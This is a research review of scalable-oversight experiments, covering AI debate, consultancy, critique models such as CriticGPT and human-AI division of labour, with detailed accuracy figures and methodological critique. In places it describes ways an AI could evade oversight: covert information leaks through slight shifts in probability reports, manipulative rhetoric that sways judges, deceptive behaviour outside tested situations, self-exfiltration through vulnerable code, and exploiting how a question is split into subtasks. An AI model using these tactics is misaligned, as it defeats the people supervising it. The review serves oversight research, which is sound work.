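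Developers can also save money by reviewing only some of the answers, but this makes accuracy harder to measure. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a scheme in which an inexpensive AI auditor flags suspicious answers. An external judge, such as a person or a debate, reviews all flagged answers and a random sample of the others. If the auditor flags 20 of 100 answers and the sampling rate is 10%, the judge reviews about 28. Because flagged answers differ from the rest, the judge's accuracy on those 28 may not match its accuracy on all 100, and it may change as the AI systems adapt. Counting each sampled unflagged answer ten times corrects for the selection, but not for any mistakes in the judge's verdicts.

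An average can also hide a rare but disastrous error. If one of the six wrong functions that the selective judge approves would expose a company's customer records, the average gives it the same weight as one that rounds a number incorrectly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI copy itself out of its developer's control. They suggest examining the lowest agent score differences instead of the average, but leave this to future work.

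Small experiments provide little evidence about rare, severe errors. If a method makes no severe errors in *n* independent tests, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A method that makes none on 100 questions could therefore still make them in about 3% of cases, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a severe error. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble real use, but a deceptive model might deliberately behave worst in situations the tests don't cover.

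Finally, a judge can reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge gives the correct verdict but may blame the wrong people, and the debate would still be a success by every measure in this section.

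Holland and colleagues prove that a debater in a formal model of debate can reveal information about a hidden fact with little effect on its chance of winning. The debater reports a series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are too far from the truth. The debater can shift each report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden fact. Over many rounds, these small shifts can reveal a great deal about it. As a partial remedy, the researchers let the opponent challenge a persistent drift across several rounds. Checking 100 rounds together catches shifts about a tenth as large as those caught by checking each round separately, but it gives the judge more work.

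Their measure is the amount of information the exchange reveals about the hidden fact, so it counts accurate hints as well as misleading ones. A simpler test for experiments with people would be to ask judges a related question that the debate was not meant to settle. In the bridge debate, judges could estimate the chance that poor maintenance was to blame, before and after the debate. If the experimenters know the real cause, a worse Brier score after the debate would show that it had misled the judges on this question, even if all of them correctly decided that the bridge was unsafe.

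## Does debate make human judges more accurate?

In experiments with people, debate's effect on judges' accuracy has ranged from a slight decrease to an increase of more than 30 percentage points. This variation seems to come mostly from what the judges lacked before the debate and what the researchers compared debate with. Debate has helped most when judges had no other way to see the evidence, and less or not at all when they could look for it themselves or already had beliefs about the subject.

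### The early experiments

The first tests found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. They did best with the story and excerpts, worse when the arguments were added, and worst with the story alone. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Those who reported reading the arguments did no better than those who reported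 ignoring them.

The writers of the arguments had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers also chose the best 16 of 32 candidate judges and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges who had only the story and the excerpts answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Judges who also had the arguments answered 72.8% correctly, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. The arguments still had no significant effect when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

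Every judge in these two experiments could search the story, and the main baseline included the excerpts the writers picked out. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the most relevant evidence, and found no benefit.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, who saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Judges also needed less evidence in debates, seeing an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with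 5.8% in consultancies.

The researchers examined the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each condition. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence. But in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had not made good use of important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to respond.

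The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Because the consultant rarely misled judges when it argued for the wrong answer, debate had few such errors to prevent.

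Khan and colleagues did find a benefit with AI debaters, again with the story hidden from the judge. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had one model write up to 16 versions of each speech and another model, which could not see the story, choose the most convincing one. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Confident verdicts were more often right. In ordinary debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

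The researchers also tested whether debate keeps working as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament between 20 AI debaters and gave each a rating like those used in chess. A debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is the trend that supporters of debate hope for, but the judges in this part of the work were AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

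Another limitation is that a program checked every quotation against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. A further limitation is that the judges lacked only information, not skill.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* tested judges who were not programmers. Across two pilots, they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. The project's author did not count this as a failure of debate, because the dishonest consultants almost never fooled anyone. One defended a wrong output by appealing to the function's "metaphorical analysis" of a sentence. The researchers used harder questions in the second pilot, but the AI systems arguing for the right answer then made more mistakes. The judges rarely used the search engine they were given, and some searched for variable names,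 which have no meaning outside the function. The pilots therefore left open whether debate can make up for a lack of programming skill.

### Judges with views about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions on the topic, unlike people who read a debate about an unfamiliar story. From a pool of 650, the researchers chose 34 people whose beliefs about COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The study included 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

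| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper highlights an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, which is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy but raised that of sceptical judges.

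Both groups were about equally accurate before getting help, so a person's general view of COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who doubts that masks work may be right that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong opinions about a subject, but it is weaker evidence that debate can correct a false belief.

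Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among all judges who started out highly confident in a wrong answer, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so after debate the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more accurate than a constant 50%, and after consultancy it was less accurate.

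### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments about which they expected participants to have weak beliefs. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They divided the 507 participants among five conditions, and each participant read only one debate or consultancy.

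A participant in the debate condition might first choose between two general statements: that people have built supersonic aircraft, or that they have not. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. The participant then chose between two specific statements, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which gave three speeches of up to 100 words, and chose again.

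Among the 92 people who read a debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet average confidence rose more with consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than with debate (from 58 to 68).

#### The low starting point

The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because the false specific statements followed from the false general ones, so erroneous judges tended to choose them. Only 20% of these judges were right before the debate, compared with 62% of grounded judges. Luck may also have played a part, because erroneous judges in the consultancy condition started at 37.5% accuracy.

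A group that starts low through bad luck will tend to improve when its members answer again, even if they learn nothing from the debate. The final score of 57.6% is inconclusive, because with 92 people its 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The nine-point gap between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups could also easily be due to chance.

The answers that people changed are better evidence. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. If people had been guessing again, both groups would have switched at about the same rate. The rates were similar with consultancy, where 16 of 39 wrong answers became right and 18 of 41 right answers became wrong. Debate therefore seems to have made people more selective about when to change their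 minds, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

Even so, erroneous judges were right only 44% of the time after the debate. An excerpt from the debate about supersonic flight suggests why. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so a person who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which account sounded more plausible. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' experiment, no program verified the debaters' evidence.

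The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, keeping 507 of about 690 responses. Because the attention check came after the debate or consultancy, the exclusions could have affected the conditions differently.

#### Related questions

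In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one specific question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after reading the debate about American policy in the 1970s, they might say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If debate had corrected their general belief about supersonic aircraft, they should have done better on the second question too.

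The judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the one after it. The second score was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because accuracy after the debate was nearly the same as when people answered the question that the debaters had discussed. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and none.

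It was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because a person who learned from the first debate that airlines flew supersonic aircraft could use that fact to answer the question about the accident. It would be more impressive if people had become better at spotting bad arguments on a new subject.

### Juries and voting

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. From people already in the study, they formed 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined each group's answers. Majority voting was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains after the debate were significant.

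The gain of nearly 20 points looks larger than the gain from debate alone, but some of it is a property of majority voting. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges each have probability *p* of being right, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is higher than *p* if *p* is above one half, and lower if *p* is below it. Suppose debate raises each judge's accuracy from 45% to 58%, a gain of 13 points, which matches the net gain among the individuals in these groups. The majority's accuracy would then rise from 43% to 62%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Voting lowers the score before debate by two points and raises the score after it by four, so the before-and-after comparison exaggerates the value of voting.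 It is fairer to compare one judge with three judges after a debate, which gives voting a benefit of about four points for three times the labour.

Confidence weighting is promising but unproven. It produced the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45. There is some reason to expect it to help, because confidence after a debate tracked accuracy. In the debate and deliberation conditions, people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but only 28% of people were that confident.

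Discussion between judges did not make them more accurate. When small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. If these results hold up, it would be better to collect the judges' votes separately than to have them discuss the debate first.

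#### AI judges in the same experiment

Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but several others barely changed.

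The paper's title states that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. This is too strong, because some of the models did correct theirs. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the AI judges could already answer many of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. A model instructed to hold a false belief might also have kept its wrong answer because it was following the instruction, rather than because it found the argument for the right answer unconvincing.

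The panels of AI judges show how juries can fail. Voting did not significantly improve their accuracy, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not help. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Without that requirement, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time.

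Diversity among the judges seemed to help. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models with different assigned identities, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of identical models. The researchers varied the models and the identities together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

### When one side argues manipulatively

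In the experiments so far, both debaters received the same kind of instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only one side uses rhetoric that exploits known weaknesses in human judgement. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not read, then decided which of two suspects was guilty. The researchers knew the culprit. In some debates neither side was manipulative. In others only the side accusing the culprit was, and in the rest only the side accusing the innocent suspect was.

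Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's chance of winning was about 17 points higher when it argued manipulatively than when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point figure is half that difference. The researchers tested four kinds of manipulation. All four estimates pointed in the same direction, but none was significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which kinds work.

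The estimate combines debates where the manipulative side was right with those where it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether manipulation helped right or wrong debaters more. If manipulation helps both equally, and honest and dishonest debaters are equally manipulative, it will not lower average accuracy. The danger is that during training, a debater could earn more reward by becoming more manipulative instead of more truthful.

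How serious this is depends on how much of an advantage the correct side has, and in these debates it had almost none. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which implies an overall accuracy of about 52%. The cases were hard partly because the researchers had picked innocent suspects whom readers of the original stories often thought guilty. When the evidence leaves judges this uncertain, rhetoric can easily affect the verdict more than the truth does. Where judges are right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, an influence of the same size would change the winner less often.

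Liu and colleagues interpret the difference between 63% and 41% as an effect of speaking order, which would make order more important than manipulation. But they used only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the difference could also mean that the first two mysteries were easier. Running each story in both orders would separate these explanations.

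Only about 30% of judges who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side was manipulative. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This suggests that warning or training judges might help, although those who noticed the manipulation may simply have been more careful readers. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence rather than matters such as motive were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

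Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, but in their experiment both sides became more persuasive together, and the side arguing for the right answer gained more from it. Liu and colleagues gave the advantage to one side, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. When a model trains by debating copies of itself, both sides could learn the same tricks, which might cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiment doesn't show whether debaters would learn to manipulate judges without being told to. They also selected debates for their potential to sway a judge, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of manipulation in general.

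### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What judges had without the debate | Judge alone | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | The story for five minutes, with excerpts | 74.8% | 72.2% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The question and two answers | About 50%, judging by stated probabilities | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The question and two answers | About 50%, judging by stated probabilities | 78% | 80% |
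| Khan and colleagues | The question and two answers | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | The code and a search engine | Not measured | 80% | 95% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Their own knowledge and beliefs | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge and beliefs | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Hidden information probably explains the largest difference in the table. Parrish and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used questions from QuALITY, but debate made no significant difference for Parrish and colleagues' judges and added 28 points for Khan and colleagues' judges. The latter had no access to the story, so the debate gave them evidence as well as arguments. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues tested how well human judges would do with the same quotations and no arguments. Parrish and colleagues' results suggest that the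 quotations might account for most of the gain. Competition between debaters may still be needed to produce the right quotations, since dishonest consultants tended to leave them out.

Strong prior beliefs seem to limit how much debate helps, but the evidence is unclear. The gain was seven points on COVID-19, where people had firm views, and 16 points on unfamiliar science. But the two experiments also differed in their questions, debaters and starting scores. Within Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with low confidence gained about four points more than those who began with high confidence, but this difference could be due to chance.

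The judges' expertise also varied. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges had experience of competitive debating, and they learned the correct answer after every session. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges for several weeks and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. Participants in Carro and colleagues' study judged only one debate each, as did those in Liu and colleagues' study after a practice round. This may be one reason they were right only 50–60% of the time. Professional supervisors would get plenty of practice, but they wouldn't learn the correct answer after each of the hardest tasks.

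The choice of baseline explains the most consistent result in the table. Wherever the consultants were competent enough to mislead people, debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points, even though its gain over judges working alone ranged from 7 points to more than 30. But all these consultants argued for a randomly assigned answer, so they were wrong about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued against it. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1% accuracy when the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time, and beaten debate when it chose correctly more often.

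## Do AI critiques and other assistance make human raters more accurate?

OpenAI researchers tested AI critiques with people in 2022 and 2024. In both studies, the critiques helped people find more flaws but did not clearly help them choose the better of two answers.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They asked raters to list as many flaws as they could in each summary. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could copy or edit. Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws without taking noticeably longer. They copied most of the flaws from the model and edited only 15.3% of those they copied.

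To test whether the longer lists were also better, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the flaws that raters listed alone to be valid, and 71% of those listed with critiques. Because raters listed more flaws with critiques, valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

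Raters also gave the model's own summaries lower ratings when they had critiques, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. These summaries had no planted flaws and no independent ground truth, so the lower ratings could be more accurate or merely more severe.

McAleese and colleagues studied code instead of summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe each one, so that the researchers knew of at least one real flaw in every program. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

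The researchers also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. On programs with bugs that an earlier rater had noticed, these reviewers wrote more complete reviews than unaided reviewers, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by removing false complaints, and reported fewer invented bugs and trivial faults than CriticGPT, though still more than unaided reviewers. Contractors who did not know the source of each review preferred the joint reviews to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided ones 62.8% of the time. There is therefore no sign that adding a person made the reviews better overall.

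Critics that list more problems catch more real bugs but also invent more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by making critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. In the file function, CriticGPT found the folder problem but also exaggerated smaller issues, such as the function opening files only for reading, and a non-programmer has no way to tell how serious these are.

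McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. This gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped people find flaws, because the critic had selected the most suspicious answers, while the 6% covers answers in general. Some people may also have accepted false complaints.

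### Finding flaws and choosing the better answer

Both teams also tested judgement more directly. Saunders and colleagues asked people to compare answers, and treated the combined opinion of five unaided people as the ground truth. Human-written critiques brought a single judge significantly closer to that opinion. Model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because detecting an effect took too much labour.

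McAleese and colleagues had firmer ground truth because they used pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this is because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each solution and could not spot the bugs. Training creates a similar imbalance, since a model produces many outputs and the reward favours those the judge accepts.

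Tests in which raters list flaws and tests in which they choose between two answers can disagree because they score different things. Raters listing flaws get credit for each real one, while raters choosing an answer have to decide which criticisms are true, how much they matter, and whether the other answer is worse. A critic that finds something wrong with every answer can therefore help raters list more flaws without helping them choose. The flaw-finding tests also used mainly outputs that contained flaws, so they did little to measure how much false criticisms lead raters to underrate good answers.

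Critics are also limited to reporting flaws they can put into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised poor summaries with how well they explained what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models, so a model may detect flaws that it never reports. Critics can also catch flaws that a detection model misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a model only to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where this model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

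### Dividing the work between people and AI

Human-AI complementarity, in which people and an AI together are more accurate than either is alone, is not the usual outcome. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall short when the AI alone outperformed the people, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

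Hybrid rating is one way around this, because it gives people only the items on which they are likely to be better. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, those were the sentences on which the AI had little confidence. If *s* is the share of items that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracies of the people and the AI on those items, then:

gain over the AI alone = *s* × (*h* − *a*)

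People judged 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, and on these their majority vote was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI. This accounts for the combination's 1.6-point gain over the AI alone, which brought its accuracy to 89.3%.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and calculated the share of valid runs that agreed with it. People judged the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. This worked because, as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped much faster than people's did. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the result may be slightly too favourable.

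### Why evidence helped more than explanations

Jain and colleagues then tried to improve people's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Their AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict. One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

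When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw it with the evidence and reasoning scored 86%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, the same display made people significantly less accurate than they would have been alone, an effect researchers call over-reliance. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the benefit and the harm largely cancelled out.

Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who see a quotation without the AI's conclusion have to reach their own, and the quotation can still be useful even if the AI's conclusion was wrong.

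One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. These raters did no better than unaided ones when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect many ignored it.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

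This finding makes the study's best result, the 91.3% accuracy from combining the AI with people who had evidence, harder to interpret. People from earlier rounds could join that experiment. In the later round, combining the AI with practised people who had no help gave 90.3% accuracy. Practice may therefore account for about half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, but the comparison is rough because the number of ratings per sentence differed between rounds.

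### A test on many kinds of task

Fact-checking is only one task, and the AI's confidence was informative there. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested the same ideas with more than 420 people on 1,886 items from nine sources. These included QuALITY, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, and three sets of conversations and agent records in which people judged whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. The researchers gave participants no assistance at first, but let them search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI entirely. The "unaided" scores may therefore include some AI help.

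The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered every item 20 times. The researchers set aside one source because the AI scored 98.3% on it, and used part of the remaining data to choose the rules for dividing items between people and the AI. On the other 952 items, people scored 49.9% by majority vote, the AI scored 68.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone. An experiment of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the result is consistent with no gain.

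The gain was small for two reasons. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for dividing items between them would have raised accuracy only about nine points above the AI's alone. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those items. On the deception tasks, it was barely higher when the AI's verdict was right than when it was wrong.

That is unfortunate, because the deception tasks are the closest to real oversight, and people and the AI had different strengths on some of them. In one set, an AI tutor sometimes tried to get its user to do something unsafe. People caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Dividing the work by type of threat might therefore be better than dividing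 it by confidence, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

#### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of help on the items where the AI was least confident. In the first, 46 new people saw the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The table shows the average accuracy of individual people on 122 of these items.

| Who answered | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) | All 122 items |
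|---|---|---|---|
| People without the researchers' help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People with the question split into subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The two suggestions raised people's accuracy by almost ten points, making them negligibly more accurate than the AI. By majority vote, people with suggestions answered 47 of the 122 items correctly and the AI answered 46. Voting reduced the benefit of the suggestions from almost ten points to about three, because unaided people did better as a group (35.2%) than individually.

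Most of the ten-point gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. About two thirds of it came from the 46 items that the AI got right, which were 38% of the total. On the 76 items that the AI got wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. Even that gain may not mean that people caught errors, because the second suggestion could be correct when the AI's main answer was wrong. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only somewhat selective.

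On 18 of the items where neither suggestion was correct, most people who saw the suggestions still reached the right answer, often because a suggestion was close to it and easy to correct. On another 15, most unaided people were right, but most of those who saw the suggestions were wrong. Some of these reversals will be due to chance, since only a few people answered each item. The suggestions seemed to do most harm on tedious questions, where people could use them to avoid careful work. They helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text.

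#### Questions split into subtasks

The other form of help was task decomposition. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, gave people those for which its confidence was below 80%, and combined all the answers into a final one. People were slightly less accurate with this help than without any.

The method failed on every deception item in the test. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An overseen model could exploit this weakness if it had any influence over how the question was split.

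On the QuALITY questions, accuracy by majority vote rose from 37.5% to 62.5% because the AI's judgement replaced human judgement. The AI passed almost none of these subtasks to people and scored the same 62.5% on its own, so the improvement is not evidence of better supervision.

### Correcting the AI or agreeing with it

Splitting results by whether the AI was right separates two things that overall accuracy combines. Let *c* be the share of items that the AI gets right, *r* people's accuracy on those items, and *w* their accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. People with help are more accurate than the AI alone only if:

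(1 − *c*) × *w* > *c* × (1 − *r*)

To be more accurate than the AI alone, human raters must correct more errors than they introduce. This becomes harder as the AI improves. When the AI is right 95% of the time, raters who catch half of its errors still do worse than the AI if they reject more than about 2.6% of its right answers.

In the first experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, people answered questions more accurately after talking to an AI model, but less accurately than the model had on its own. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question an OpenAI model as much as they liked, and knew that it was usually right. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants scored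 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers.

They corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors, but gave wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right. In 20 of the corrections, the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people either noticed that the model had contradicted itself or pieced the right answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

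Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. This did not significantly increase their overall gain, but they were more accurate than the other participants on the questions the model had got wrong. Improvement on those questions is more valuable, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and it needs to be repeated.

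The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each judged 48 questions in the same four areas over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. For the Lojban sentences, the list might include a question about the exact meaning of a particular verb.

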